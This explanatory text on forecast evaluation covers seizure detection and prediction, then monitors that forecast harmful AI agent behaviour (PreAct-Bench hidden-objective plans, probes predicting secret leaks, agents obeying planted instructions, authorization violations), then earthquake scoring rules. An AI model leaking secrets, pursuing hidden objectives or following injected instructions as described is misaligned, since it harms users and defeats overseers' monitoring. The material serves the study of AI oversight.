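*SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing seizure detectors, distinguishes two ways of scoring. Sample-based scoring compares the detector's output with an expert's labels second by second. Event-based scoring checks whether each seizure overlaps with an alarm and whether each alarm overlaps with a seizure.

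The two can rank detectors in opposite orders. For example, a day might include one seizure of 240 seconds and three of 20 seconds. Detector A marks the whole long seizure, misses the short ones and raises five false alarms of 6 seconds each, spread over the day. Detector B marks 5 seconds of every seizure and nothing else.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, by seconds | 80% | 7% |
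| Precision, by seconds | 89% | 100% |
| Recall, by events | 25% | 100% |
| Precision, by events | 17% | 100% |

A doctor who wants to know how many seizures a patient had would choose B, though it gives little information about how long each seizure lasted. Dan and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of figures.

Event-based scoring requires decisions about what one event is, and SzCORE fixes them in advance:

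- Any overlap between an alarm and a seizure counts as a hit, however short.
- An alarm may come up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it, since even experts disagree about when a seizure starts and ends.
- Events less than 90 seconds apart count as one.
- Events longer than 5 minutes count as several.

Without the last rule, a detector could leave one alarm on all day and catch every seizure with no false alarms counted. Under the rule, an hour-long alarm counts as twelve alarms, and each of the twelve that does not overlap a seizure is a false alarm.

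The framework's combined score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). It ranks detectors in the same order as the critical success index used for tornado forecasts. A detector that never raises an alarm gets zero, which is partly why *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well language-model agents analyze EEGs, uses this type of scoring.

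In 2025 a public challenge scored 28 detection algorithms under the SzCORE rules. The test data were 4,360 hours of unpublished scalp recordings from 65 hospital patients, in which three experts had marked 398 seizures (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*). The winner had an average F1 of 32%. It caught 37% of seizures, 29% of its alarms were real, and it raised 1.34 false alarms a day. Developers had reported notably better results from their own tests. The best algorithm also varied by patient. The one with the best average rank across patients was not the winner, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

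Forecasting seizures should be even harder than detecting them, because a forecast has to be made before the seizure starts. Forecasters could still do better than the detectors did in the challenge, because the detectors were tested on new patients, while the most successful forecasters used electrodes inside the skull and were trained on the same person's earlier seizures.

### Why the early successes did not last

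Early seizure-forecasting algorithms seemed to work around 2000, but stricter tests found no evidence that they did better than chance, Kuhlmann and colleagues recount. Iasemidis, Sackellares and colleagues made one of the boldest claims in 2005, reporting that they could predict 92.3% of seizures about 91 minutes ahead, with one false warning every 8.27 hours. The data came from two patients, and nobody has reproduced the result, according to DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019), in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*. Florian Mormann and colleagues reviewed the field in 2007 and could not conclude that seizures were predictable at all.

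One fault was in-sample tuning, which means choosing an algorithm's settings using the same seizures on which it is later tested. If a researcher tries 20 useless settings, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. According to Feldwisch-Drentrup (2010), retrospective studies that corrected for in-sample tuning found significant predictions in only some patients.

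Researchers often had little more than the EEG from just before each seizure, which is enough to measure recall but not how often an algorithm raises false alarms. Winterhalder and colleagues note that checking a limit of one false alarm a day takes at least 24 hours of seizure-free recording. If a patient has three seizures a month, showing with 95% confidence that false alarms are no more frequent than seizures takes 30 days without a false alarm, by the rule of three. In later work, Kuhlmann and colleagues found that algorithms tested on short or selected recordings generally appeared to perform better than those tested on large datasets.

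The early studies also rarely asked how many seizures a forecaster would catch by luck.

### Time under warning

Luck can catch a surprising number. Consider a forecaster that ignores the EEG and raises alarms at random, f times an hour on average, each with an occurrence period of T hours. Winterhalder and colleagues give its expected recall:

recall of random alarms = 1 − e^(−fT)

With an average of one alarm an hour and an occurrence period of 50 minutes, a forecaster that raises alarms at random catches 1 − e^(−0.83), or 57%, of seizures. One that raises alarms at exact one-hour intervals catches 83%, because its warnings cover 50 minutes of every 60.

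The clock beats the random forecaster only because random alarms sometimes overlap, which leaves more of the day uncovered. In both cases the expected recall is the share of time under warning. This makes that share a better yardstick than the number of alarms. David Snyder and colleagues at NeuroVista, a company developing an implanted warning device, built a measure on it in 2008. As DiLorenzo and colleagues describe it, the measure is the forecaster's recall minus the recall that chance would achieve with the same proportion of time under warning. If ρ is that proportion, then

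improvement over chance = recall − ρ

Because seizures take up very little time, ρ is nearly equal to the false-positive rate computed by counting seconds. Snyder's measure is therefore close to the Peirce score applied to continuous time.

With few seizures, a positive difference may still be luck. If a useless device is under warning for a share ρ of the time, each seizure has a probability ρ of falling inside a warning. The chance of catching at least n of N independent seizures is then the binomial sum that *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* uses as its significance test:

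P = sum over k from n to N of C(N, k) × ρᵏ × (1 − ρ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k seizures out of N. A device that warns 30% of the time would catch an average of three out of ten seizures by chance alone.

| Seizures caught, out of 10 | Chance of catching at least this many by luck |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 4.7% |
| 7 | 1.1% |

A device that caught five of the ten seizures would have a recall of 50%, but this would not be convincing evidence of skill. It would have to catch at least six to pass the usual 5% test.

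The calculation treats the ten seizures as independent, but seizures often come in clusters. Suppose the ten came in two clusters of five, and a warning either covers a whole cluster or misses it. Catching six or more then requires catching both clusters, which happens by chance 0.3² = 9% of the time. Researchers therefore often score only "lead" seizures, which follow a long enough quiet period without seizures. NeuroVista required eight hours, and *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* required four. Follow-on seizures are much easier to predict, so a shorter quiet period usually improves the score, as *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data* warns.

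A forecaster can beat chance and still not be useful. Winterhalder and colleagues tested a well-known algorithm on 582 hours of recordings with 88 seizures, using an occurrence period of 30 minutes. It caught 21% of seizures at one false alarm a day and 42% at 3.6. Random alarms at the same rates would have caught about 2% and 7%. But at ordinary seizure rates, even one false alarm a day means ten false alarms for every seizure.

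*Enhancing seizure prediction using a DC-SA-EBiLSTM framework with self-attention mechanism* reports 100% recall for 8 of 11 patients. One of those eight had 0.907 false alarms an hour. If each alarm covered the following hour, random alarms at that rate would catch 60% of seizures, and would catch all of five seizures about 8% of the time.

### Surrogate forecasters

The formulas above describe a useless forecaster that raises alarms at a steady average rate. Real algorithms raise alarms less steadily because the EEG changes with sleep and stays altered after a seizure. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, stress that a forecaster can depart from this steady rate without having any skill. Beating the formula is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show skill.

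Testing the alarms against surrogates, which are sets of false seizure times, makes fewer assumptions. The researcher keeps the real alarms, shuffles the intervals between seizures to create a surrogate, and scores the alarms again. The researcher repeats this many times and checks whether the alarms scored better on the real seizure times than on at least 95% of the surrogates. Shuffling keeps the number of seizures and the lengths of the intervals between them, but breaks any link with the alarms.

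Shuffling the seizure times requires a fair number of seizures. Four intervals can be arranged in only 24 ways, so even a perfect forecaster can't get a p-value below about 4%. Shuffling also doesn't preserve how an algorithm behaves after a seizure, such as raising a burst of alarms while the EEG recovers. Andrzejak and colleagues propose keeping the real seizure times and randomizing the alarms, while preserving whichever alarm patterns the researcher chooses. They tested both their method and the formula on artificial forecasters they knew had no skill. When alarms were far apart on average, some of these forecasters passed the formula's test more often than its significance level allowed.

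### The first implanted warning device

NeuroVista's device was the first to be tested prospectively in people. Surgeons in Melbourne implanted it in 15 patients, who had reported between 2 and 12 disabling seizures a month. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a unit in the chest, which passed them to a hand-held module. The module showed a red light when a seizure was likely, white when the risk was intermediate and blue when a seizure was unlikely.

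The trial had two phases. In the first, the device only recorded, and the engineers used the recordings to train a separate algorithm for each patient. To advance to the second phase, an algorithm had to show the red light for more than 65% of the recorded seizures and do better than chance. Fourteen patients completed the first phase, and 11 of their algorithms passed. In the second phase, the lights were switched on, and the device forecast seizures that had not yet happened.

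Kuhlmann and colleagues report four months of results for nine patients, and the predictions were better than chance for all nine. The table shows the best three. Its last column gives the result of the binomial formula for each patient's figures.

| Seizures in the test | Recall | Time under red light | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 86% | 27% | less than 1 in 10,000 |
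| 3 | 100% | 31% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 3% | 1 in 37,000 |

The device caught every seizure in two patients. For one of them, the red light was on nearly a third of the time. If nine useless devices each had a 3% chance of such a result, at least one would achieve it 24% of the time. For the other patient, the light was on 3% of the time, and luck is not a plausible explanation. In the remaining six patients, the device caught 54% to 71% of seizures, with the light on 15% to 41% of the time.

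These results cover only patients whose algorithms had already passed a test, so they overstate what a new patient could expect. DiLorenzo and colleagues, who include two former NeuroVista employees, chose two stretches of data to illustrate perfect recall, and most red lights in both were false alarms. In one, the red light came on six times in 14 days and two seizures followed. In the other, it came on eight times in 19 days and three seizures followed.

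DiLorenzo and colleagues call the blue light even more effective, because its all-clear was right 100% of the time in four patients and 98% in a fifth. An all-clear given at random would also almost always be right, since a patient with three seizures a month has none in 99.6% of hours. The blue light's accuracy therefore has to be compared with chance, and only about five of the 14 algorithms did better than chance on it.

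Many algorithms needed retraining about every four months. The trial also found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after patients used the lights for four months, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Prediction contests

A handful of teams entered the first two public contests, in 2007 and 2009, and none beat chance. Two much larger contests followed on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The 2014 winner had an AUROC of 0.84 on recordings from people and dogs. Its performance fell by 8% on a much larger dataset, which suggests that overfitting accounted for only a small part of the result.

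The 2016 contest used data from the three NeuroVista patients whose seizures had been hardest to predict, covering 1,139 seizures over 1,326 days. *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution* reports more than 10,000 algorithms from 478 teams. The best had an AUROC of 0.81, which is encouraging because the original device had worked poorly for these patients.

Contests repeat the problem of in-sample tuning on a larger scale. If 10,000 useless algorithms were tested at the 5% level, about 500 would pass by chance. Kuhlmann and colleagues therefore call for corrections for the number of entries, and the organizers also tested leading algorithms on data that no contestant had seen. After such a correction, the 2016 results showed that some groups of algorithms did better than others, but not that any one algorithm was best for a given patient.

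Entrants also had an easier task than a warning device would, because they sorted separate ten-minute clips into "before a seizure" and "between seizures". An AUROC on these clips measures how well an algorithm ranks them, but not how much of an ordinary week the patient would spend under warning.

### Each patient's own rate

A warning can be correct even if no seizure follows. Suppose a patient's risk for the day rises from 2% to 20%. A forecast of 20% is then correct, although four out of five such days will pass without a seizure. The neurologist Michael Privitera told MDedge, a medical news site, that the tendency to have a seizure may really have gone up in such cases, but researchers can observe only the seizures. Many researchers have since moved from yes/no predictions to probabilities, which they can check for calibration.

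The move gained support from devices that record for months or years. In *Seizure forecasting*, Baud, Proix and colleagues credit these recordings with showing that seizures follow cycles. A person's risk may rise and fall over days or weeks as well as over 24 hours. In one analysis of recordings from devices implanted in 18 people, models that included cycles at several timescales could forecast risk days ahead for most of the participants.

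Probability forecasts also need a stricter baseline than random alarms. Suppose a researcher follows two patients for 100 days each, and one has seizures on 20 days and the other on 2. A forecaster that gives the first patient 20% every day and the second 2% every day has an AUROC of 0.5 within each patient, because its forecast is the same on seizure days as on other days. Pooling the 200 days raises the AUROC to 0.73, because most seizure days belong to the patient with the higher forecast. Pooling runs from a reckless agent and a careful one would inflate a monitor's AUROC in the same way.

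A forecaster should therefore at least beat each patient's own average seizure rate. If a patient's seizures follow a known rhythm, the baseline should include it. Someone who already knows that their seizures come at night gains nothing from having a device implanted in their brain that gives the same forecast.

Chang, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting*, used the simpler of these baselines, which they call the Napkin method. It sets the chance of a seizure tomorrow to the share of the past 90 days that had one. They compared it with five models that used only patients' seizure diaries. One, from Philippa Karoly's laboratory, fits repeating cycles to past seizures. Another, a statistical model from Proix and colleagues, lets the seizure rate depend on the patient's history. The other three were neural networks. The test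 set held 1,101 diaries from an app and 36 from patients whom research staff contacted every week.

None of the five did better than the Napkin method across AUROC, AUPRC and the Brier score. On the app diaries, their AUROCs were barely above 0.5, and the cycle model was significantly worse than the simple average. The cycle model gave high probabilities to too many quiet days around the peak of each cycle.

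The usual chance test would have hidden this failure. Chang and colleagues also shuffled each model's daily forecasts 1,000 times and checked whether the original order scored in the top 5%. On the app diaries, every model passed for more than 20% of patients on every measure, and so did the Napkin method. A moving average can pass because it rises during months when seizures are more frequent, and shuffling destroys that match. The test can show that forecasts contain some information, but not that a model predicts seizures better than the patient's recent average.

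Scores are also comparable only among patients with similar seizure rates. A forecast that always states the patient's correct average rate gets a Brier score of 0.03 for a patient with one seizure day a month and 0.21 for a patient with nine, though it is no more skillful for the first patient. AUPRC also varied with the seizure rate, as it usually does.

This is strong evidence against forecasting from diaries alone with current methods. It contradicts the neurologist Mark Cook's hope, expressed in Physician's Weekly, that the timing of past events might be enough. But inaccurate diaries may explain this result. In the NeuroVista trial, patients logged anywhere from 6% to more than 13 times the number of seizures the device confirmed. A model that predicted real seizures perfectly would have scored badly against such records. Chang and colleagues also had to average the cycle model's hourly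 forecasts over each day, which may have obscured its pattern.

Forecasts from EEGs and wearable sensors could still do better, but researchers have tested few of them prospectively. Karoly, Stirling and colleagues (2026), in *Seizure forecasting*, also argue that judging a forecast requires knowing its use. A modest improvement on the patient's average might be enough to choose a good week for diagnostic monitoring. A doctor who adjusts drug doses by the forecast needs far more accuracy, and a patient who trusts a wrong all-clear could be badly hurt.

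## Predicting harm from an agent's first steps

A warning about an AI agent has to come early enough for someone to act on it. *PreAct-Bench*, published in June 2026, tests whether monitors can recognize harmful behavior while the agent is still preparing for it.

Each test case is a plan of 5 to 10 steps for completing a task. The researchers cut the plan off just before the first openly unethical step. In one example, a professor wants consistent grading in a course with more than 300 students. The first six steps introduce a rubric, train the teaching assistants and give the professor a final review of all grades. In the hidden seventh step, which only 3 of 15 models predicted, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students.

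### Making and checking the test cases

GPT-5-mini wrote two plans for each task, one honest and one with a hidden objective, and no agent carried them out. The tasks cover five domains: academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The honest plans serve as hard negatives because both plans in a pair have the same stated task, so a monitor can't tell them apart by learning which tasks are risky.

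The first drafts of the dishonest plans contained telltale phrases such as "presented as". The researchers replaced these with neutral wording, changing at most a quarter of any step's text. GPT-4o then rated each step separately. It rated steps from the dishonest plans about as ethical as the others, but about twice as closely related to the hidden objective.

Some telltale phrases may have survived, because the published grading example still describes the final review as "framed as quality assurance". Monitors may therefore be responding to a style of writing, as the text detector did on AgentDrift. The researchers did not test a simple text detector, which could have revealed this.

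At least two people also rated each of 40 cases per domain on a scale from 0 (completely ethical) to 5 (completely unethical). Their agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.46 for yes/no judgments and 0.47 for the full scale.

### Scores for people and monitors

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. The table gives averages over the five domains, first for monitors given every step before the cut and then for monitors given only the first 40% of those steps.

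| Forecaster | F1, all steps before the cut | F1, first 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.796 | 0.27 |
| Probe of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a safety classifier | 0.261 | 0.15 |

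The probe is a logistic regression on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the plan. Safety classifiers did worst, probably because their training covers openly harmful text. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped raters whose F1 was below 0.3. GPT-5-mini wrote the plans, so the researchers left it out of the ranking.

Most monitors did far worse with fewer steps, but in every domain GPT-4o did better with 40% of the steps than with all of them. The researchers don't explain this, and it casts some doubt on the 40% results.

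Letting a model reason before it answered usually lowered its F1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, fell from 0.796 to 0.588. The researchers find this concerning, but the drop may partly reflect the choice of threshold. The monitors gave suspicion scores from 0 to 100, and a model that gives lower scores after reasoning may need a lower threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have shown whether reasoning made the models worse at telling harmful runs from harmless ones or only shifted their scores. The prompt also asked whether the steps shown contained anything unethical, rather than whether an unethical step would follow, so the results may understate how well these models can forecast.

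### F1 and the base rate

A forecaster that warns about every case has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, which gives

F1 of constant warnings = 2π / (1 + π)

Half the cases in PreAct-Bench are unethical, so a forecaster that flags every case would score 0.667. Two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, average exactly that score. Gemma3-4B's error rates show that it flagged nearly every case in four of the five domains.

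For any forecaster with recall R and false-positive rate F,

F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this formula to the models' overall error rates. The range for GPT-5.4 reflects uncertainty about its false-positive rate, explained below.

| Forecaster | F1 at a base rate of 50% | At 8% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns every time | 0.667 | 0.148 | 0.002 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
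| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.30–0.82 |

On balanced data GPT-OSS-120B scores lower than constant warnings, yet it flagged 38% of the unethical plans and only about 0.4% of the ethical ones. Gemma3-27B flagged 86% and 14%. It easily beats GPT-OSS-120B at a base rate of 50%, but is slightly behind at 8% and far behind at 0.1%. A developer who chose a monitor by its F1 on balanced data could therefore pick the wrong one for rare events. (The 50% figures for the two open models are higher than their published averages, 0.839 and 0.455, mainly because the published F1 scores and error rates for daily life don't match.)

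*HINTBench* (2026), another test of agent monitors, reports separate F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases, as well as an average. If that is a plain average of the two, a monitor that always warns would score only 33 out of 100 on the benchmark's balanced data. The best model's average F1 was 80 on full trajectories and 64 on trajectories cut off after the first risky action. Averaging removes the advantage of always warning, but the score still depends on the base rate.

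### Precision at 8%

PreAct-Bench recalculates precision, the share of warnings that are correct, for a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at that base rate. No model in the main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical plans, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest, missing 27% with a precision of 89%, and it met both conditions in academia and law.

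The 8% is the share of user queries that were malicious in studies of chatbot conversations. The researchers acknowledge that it is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. A model can refuse a malicious request, and an agent can do harm that nobody asked for. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to decline. The rate of harmful acts by agents could be far below 8%.

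GPT-5.4's perfect precision means that it raised no false alarms, but how much this guarantees depends on the number of ethical plans. The researchers don't state that number outright. Their error rates move in steps of roughly 1/200 in each domain, which implies about 1,000 ethical plans in total. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could then be as high as 0.3%. GPT-5.4's recall was 69%, so its precision is

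- at least 95% at a base rate of 8%
- at least 19% at a base rate of 0.1%
- at least 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

These limits apply only to ethical plans like those GPT-5-mini writes. Real agents' logs are longer and messier, and could trigger more false alarms.

### Scoring models against human ratings

Yes/no answers don't show how confident a monitor is, so the researchers also compared the models' ratings with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each model ten times to predict the next step and say whether it was malicious. To get the model's rating, they halved the number of "malicious" answers and rounded up, so five out of ten became a 3.

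The comparison used the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories. Let Mₖ be the probability the model gives to ratings of k or lower, and Hₖ the share of human ratings at k or lower. Then

ranked probability score = (1/5) × sum over k from 0 to 5 of (Mₖ − Hₖ)²

Lower scores are better, and a rating far from the human ratings gets a higher score than one nearby. If two people rate a plan 2 and 4, a model rating of 3 scores 0.1 and a model rating of 5 scores 0.3.

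Gemma3-27B, the open model with the highest F1, had the worst score, 0.744. GPT-5.4 scored 0.404. Reasoning, which had lowered F1, improved Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 0.425 to 0.251. The researchers say that repeated sampling works better than asking a model directly for a rating, but direct ratings scored better for all seven models they tested both ways. The best scores from direct ratings were about 0.18.

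Even a score of 0.18 is unimpressive. The researchers say the human ratings were spread roughly evenly over the scale. If the spread were exactly even, a forecaster that ignored the plan and gave each rating a probability of 1/6 would score 0.19 or better.

Agreement with human raters also doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because the raters judged how unethical a plan was, not how likely it was to end in harm. Suppose they give a slightly dubious plan a 1, and plans like it lead to harm once in 10,000 runs. A model that also answers 1 gets a perfect score, although a 1 on this scale corresponds to one or two "malicious" predictions out of ten. Testing calibration requires real outcomes, which an evaluator could get by restarting a real agent many times from the same point and counting the harmful continuations.

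### How early a running agent's acts become predictable

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested forecasts on agents acting in a mock workspace. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that it must not share. Another agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and sometimes the first agent shares it. A probe reads the first agent's activations before each model call produces any output. The table shows how well the probe ranked calls made by the open model Qwen3-32B for each question.

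| Question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Will this episode ever leak? | 0.53 |
| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 |
| Will the next call leak? | 0.75 |
| Will this call leak? | 0.96 |

Raghav compared calls only within the same scenario and round, so the probe couldn't score better just because leaks tend to come early. Its forecasts were barely better than chance until shortly before the act.

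On new episodes, with a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in harmless control episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. Leaks made up about 2% of all calls, and only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks. The probe also flagged at least one call in 59% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked, so stopping the agent at every flag would interrupt most harmless work. A stricter threshold, which flagged about 5% of the episodes without leaks, caught 26% of the episodes with leaks.

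Sometimes an early forecast is impossible in principle. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave agents pairs of tasks that differ only in one fact, such as a line in a policy, that determines whether an action is authorized. Until the agent reads that fact, the two tasks are identical, so no forecaster can tell which run will become a violation. A probe's AUROC was only 0.58 just after the agent read the fact, but 0.94 once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to act.

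Probes can also learn to detect an attack instead of predicting whether it will succeed. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) trained a probe to separate unsafe runs, in which the agent followed planted instructions, from all others. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the probe perfectly separated runs containing a planted instruction from clean ones, even when the agent had resisted the attack. Its AUROC for predicting which attacked runs would turn unsafe was only 0.67. Training a probe on attacked runs alone raised this to 0.85, up to two steps ahead in runs of three steps. A simple text classifier did equally well. Trained text classifiers also came close to the probes in Raghav's tests and, at the moment of decision, in those of Fayyazi and colleagues. Reading activations therefore adds little when the text and labeled training examples are available.

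### Lead time, baselines and prevention

A monitor can always warn earlier if its users accept more false alarms. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of a system called Pro2Guard, shows that earlier warnings can bring many more false alarms. ProbGuard sorts an agent's situation into a few states, such as "stove on, nobody in the kitchen", and estimates from past runs how often one state leads to another. It warns when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated self-driving cars.

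| Threshold | Longest warning before a violation | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning means little because the monitor also flagged every safe run at that threshold. Warning times also varied widely, and at the threshold of 0.3, one violation came only 0.01 seconds after the warning. Wang and colleagues call the probabilities well calibrated, but they measured lead time and false alarms and did not compare the probabilities with observed frequencies.

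*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes lead times easier to compare by setting every monitor's threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate on successful runs. Its monitor predicts ordinary task failures, which are much more common than dangerous acts. It caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but only just before the run ended.

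An early forecast should also beat the best prediction available before the run began. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only fixed properties of programming tasks reached an AUROC of 0.841, which is within the range of systems that monitor the agent as it works. Much of those systems' apparent ability to predict failure may therefore come from identifying hard tasks, just as a seizure forecaster can score well by identifying which patients have the most seizures.

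A predictor can also lose calibration when applied to a new agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) found that these calibration errors were concentrated in specific agents, so an average over all agents could hide them.

Acting on a correct warning may only delay the harm. Fayyazi and colleagues used a probe to flag actions, then altered the agent's activations and made it redo the flagged turn. For the open model Gemma-4, this cut violations at that turn from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the prevented violations still happened within the next six turns. Checking every action, instead of just one, reduced the share of runs that ended in a violation from 68% to 15%.

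## Earthquakes: proper scoring rules when every probability is small

A monitor that reads an agent's activations can give a high score just before a dangerous act, but earthquake forecasts are rarely that definite. For the days before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, one estimate put the chance of a shock above magnitude 5.5 near the town at about 1 in 1,000. Serafini and colleagues use that value as their main example in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. Most forecasts for a given place and week are far lower, so an alert threshold of 50% would never trigger. Seismologists therefore score the stated probabilities directly. To do this, they must decide which score to use and how many earthquakes they need to tell two forecasters apart.

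### Rules fixed before the earthquakes

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international program that tests forecasts against future earthquakes. It grew out of a Californian experiment whose entrants had to submit five-year forecasts before 1 January 2006. By 2018 it was testing more than 400 models and model versions at four centers (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, 2018).

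Before an experiment starts, the participants agree on the region, the map cells and magnitude ranges, the forecast period, the scores, and the official earthquake catalog that will supply the outcomes. Nobody may reinterpret the catalog afterwards. Each model gives an expected number of earthquakes for each cell. Modelers whose forecasts change from day to day submit their code, and the testing center runs it.

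These rules are meant to make the test prospective. Many researchers instead hold back some past earthquakes and test a model on those. Schorlemmer and colleagues object that the modelers may already know what happened and unknowingly build that knowledge into the model. Someone who designs an agent monitor after reading about last year's incidents has the same problem, even if the training data includes none of them.

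CSEP keeps the forecasts, so researchers can apply new scores to them years later. This is fair to the modelers if both the old and new scores are proper, because an honest forecast then has the best expected score under either. But an evaluator who tries several scores after seeing the outcomes can still pick the one that favors a preferred model, so naming the main score in advance is safer.

### Ten years of forecasts for Italy

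CSEP's Italian experiments began in August 2009 on a map of 8,993 cells, each roughly 10 km across. *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) covers the first five years.

Four models made a new forecast every day for earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above. There were 97 such earthquakes in 1,826 days, or about one for every 170,000 forecasts, each covering one cell on one day. The best model was a version of ETAS, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, which is the standard statistical model in the field. ETAS starts with a steady background rate of earthquakes. Every earthquake then raises the expected rate nearby, and the increase fades with time and distance. This version forecast 14% more earthquakes than occurred and got their locations about right. Two other models confined aftershocks to too small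 an area.

A programming error made the fourth model forecast 342 times as many earthquakes as occurred. The developers corrected the code during the experiment, but the rules did not allow CSEP to count the new version. The test would no longer be prospective if developers could replace a model after seeing it fail, though the rule seems harsh here because the corrected model apparently did well later.

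The five-year forecasts covered earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above. Only 14 occurred, though all 19 models had forecast fewer. Ten belonged to one sequence in the Emilia region in 2012, and five of the 14 fell in the same map cell. The best model used known faults as well as historical earthquakes, while most models based on recent instrument records did badly. In California, the locations of recent small shocks had been among the best predictors, so a ranking from one region may not hold in another.

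Taroni and colleagues urge caution because 14 earthquakes is a small sample. Ten years of data gave similar results. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found that the best models used fault information and earthquake catalogs covering more than a century. The models' rankings were stable over time, but no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

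Clustering also affects CSEP's tests, several of which assume that earthquakes occur independently. Under that assumption, five earthquakes in one quiet cell are almost impossible, so a model can fail even if its average rates are right. Taroni and colleagues partly allowed for this by rejecting models at the 1% level instead of the usual 5%. Agent failures could cluster too, for example if one faulty tool caused ten of them in an afternoon.

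### Why the Brier and log scores are proper

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't influence p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is the extra expected penalty for a wrong forecast. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability is the only way to get the lowest expected score. This makes the Brier score strictly proper.

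The expected log score is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope as q changes is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected score falls until q reaches p and then rises. The log score is therefore strictly proper too. Subtracting its value at q = p gives the extra penalty for a wrong forecast:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

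For small probabilities, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so this simplifies to

extra log penalty ≈ p ln(p/q) + q − p

The table applies both formulas to an agent that does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks.

| Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty per million tasks | Extra log penalty per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 | 140 |
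| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.040 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.810 | 670 |

The two scores rank errors differently. The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between q and p, so it penalizes a forecast of zero less than any forecast more than twice the true probability. The log score depends mainly on the ratio, so it penalizes a tenfold understatement more than a threefold overstatement. For dangerous acts, the log score's ranking is usually more sensible.

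### Each score as an average of decision costs

The cost-based threshold from card fraud explains the disagreement. If the costs of a false alarm and a miss are scaled to sum to 1, the threshold t equals the cost of a false alarm, and a miss costs 1 − t.

Many users with different thresholds can rely on the same forecast q. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below q has a false alarm. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above q has a miss. Adding up the losses from these errors, with a weight w(t) for each threshold t, gives a proper score, and the weights determine which one.

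- Constant weights, w(t) = 2, give the Brier score. For a harmless case, the total is the integral of 2t from 0 to q, which is q².
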